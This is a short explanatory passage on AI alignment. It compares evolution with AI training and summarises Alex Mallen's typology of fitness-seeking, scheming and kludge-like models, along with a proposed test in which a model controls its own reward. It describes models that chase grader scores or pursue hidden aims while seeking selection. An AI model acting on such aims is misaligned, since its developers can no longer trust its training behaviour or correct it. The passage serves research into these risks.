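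Our ancestors had never heard of inclusive genetic fitness, but language models have read about reward models and evaluations before reinforcement learning begins. *Demand characteristics* argues that a model can therefore reason about what its trainers are grading, and that training may strengthen this reasoning because it happens to earn high scores. So the human case is a poor guide to whether a model will aim at what training selects for.

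The comparison with evolution may still be a good guide to whether the model will aim at what its developers wanted. For people, IGF was the only thing that could count as the target. For an AI, the grader's score and human good are different targets, and a model that pursues the score misses human good, the target that matters to Soares. But unlike most people, who ignore what selection rewarded, the model is aiming at exactly what training rewarded.

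Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), describes three kinds of AI, with different motivations, that could do about equally well in training. A *fitness-seeker* wants high reward, or wants developers to select it for use, or something close to these. A *schemer* wants something else and tries to be selected as a way to get it. A *kludge* has many separate motives that together happen to produce the behaviour training favours. People in their ancestral environment were probably most like kludges. Developers can't tell from good behaviour in training alone which of the three kinds of AI they have.

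Mallen argues that training might favour fitness-seekers because a single simple aim works in every task. A schemer must also keep working out that being selected serves its real aim, and this extra reasoning could weaken if training never makes use of it. But Mallen thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and he doesn't expect real models to match any of the types exactly. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), he calls the misalignment of current models "somewhat incoherent", though he thinks it increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. The evidence so far therefore suggests a mixture of types.

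Mallen also proposes a test that resembles Soares's imaginary offers. Developers would give a model full control over its own training in a sealed environment, tell it so, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its current reward should do so at once, even if its developers would then refuse to release it. But the model may not believe the developers, just as Tekofsky expected people to distrust a stranger who offers them brain surgery.
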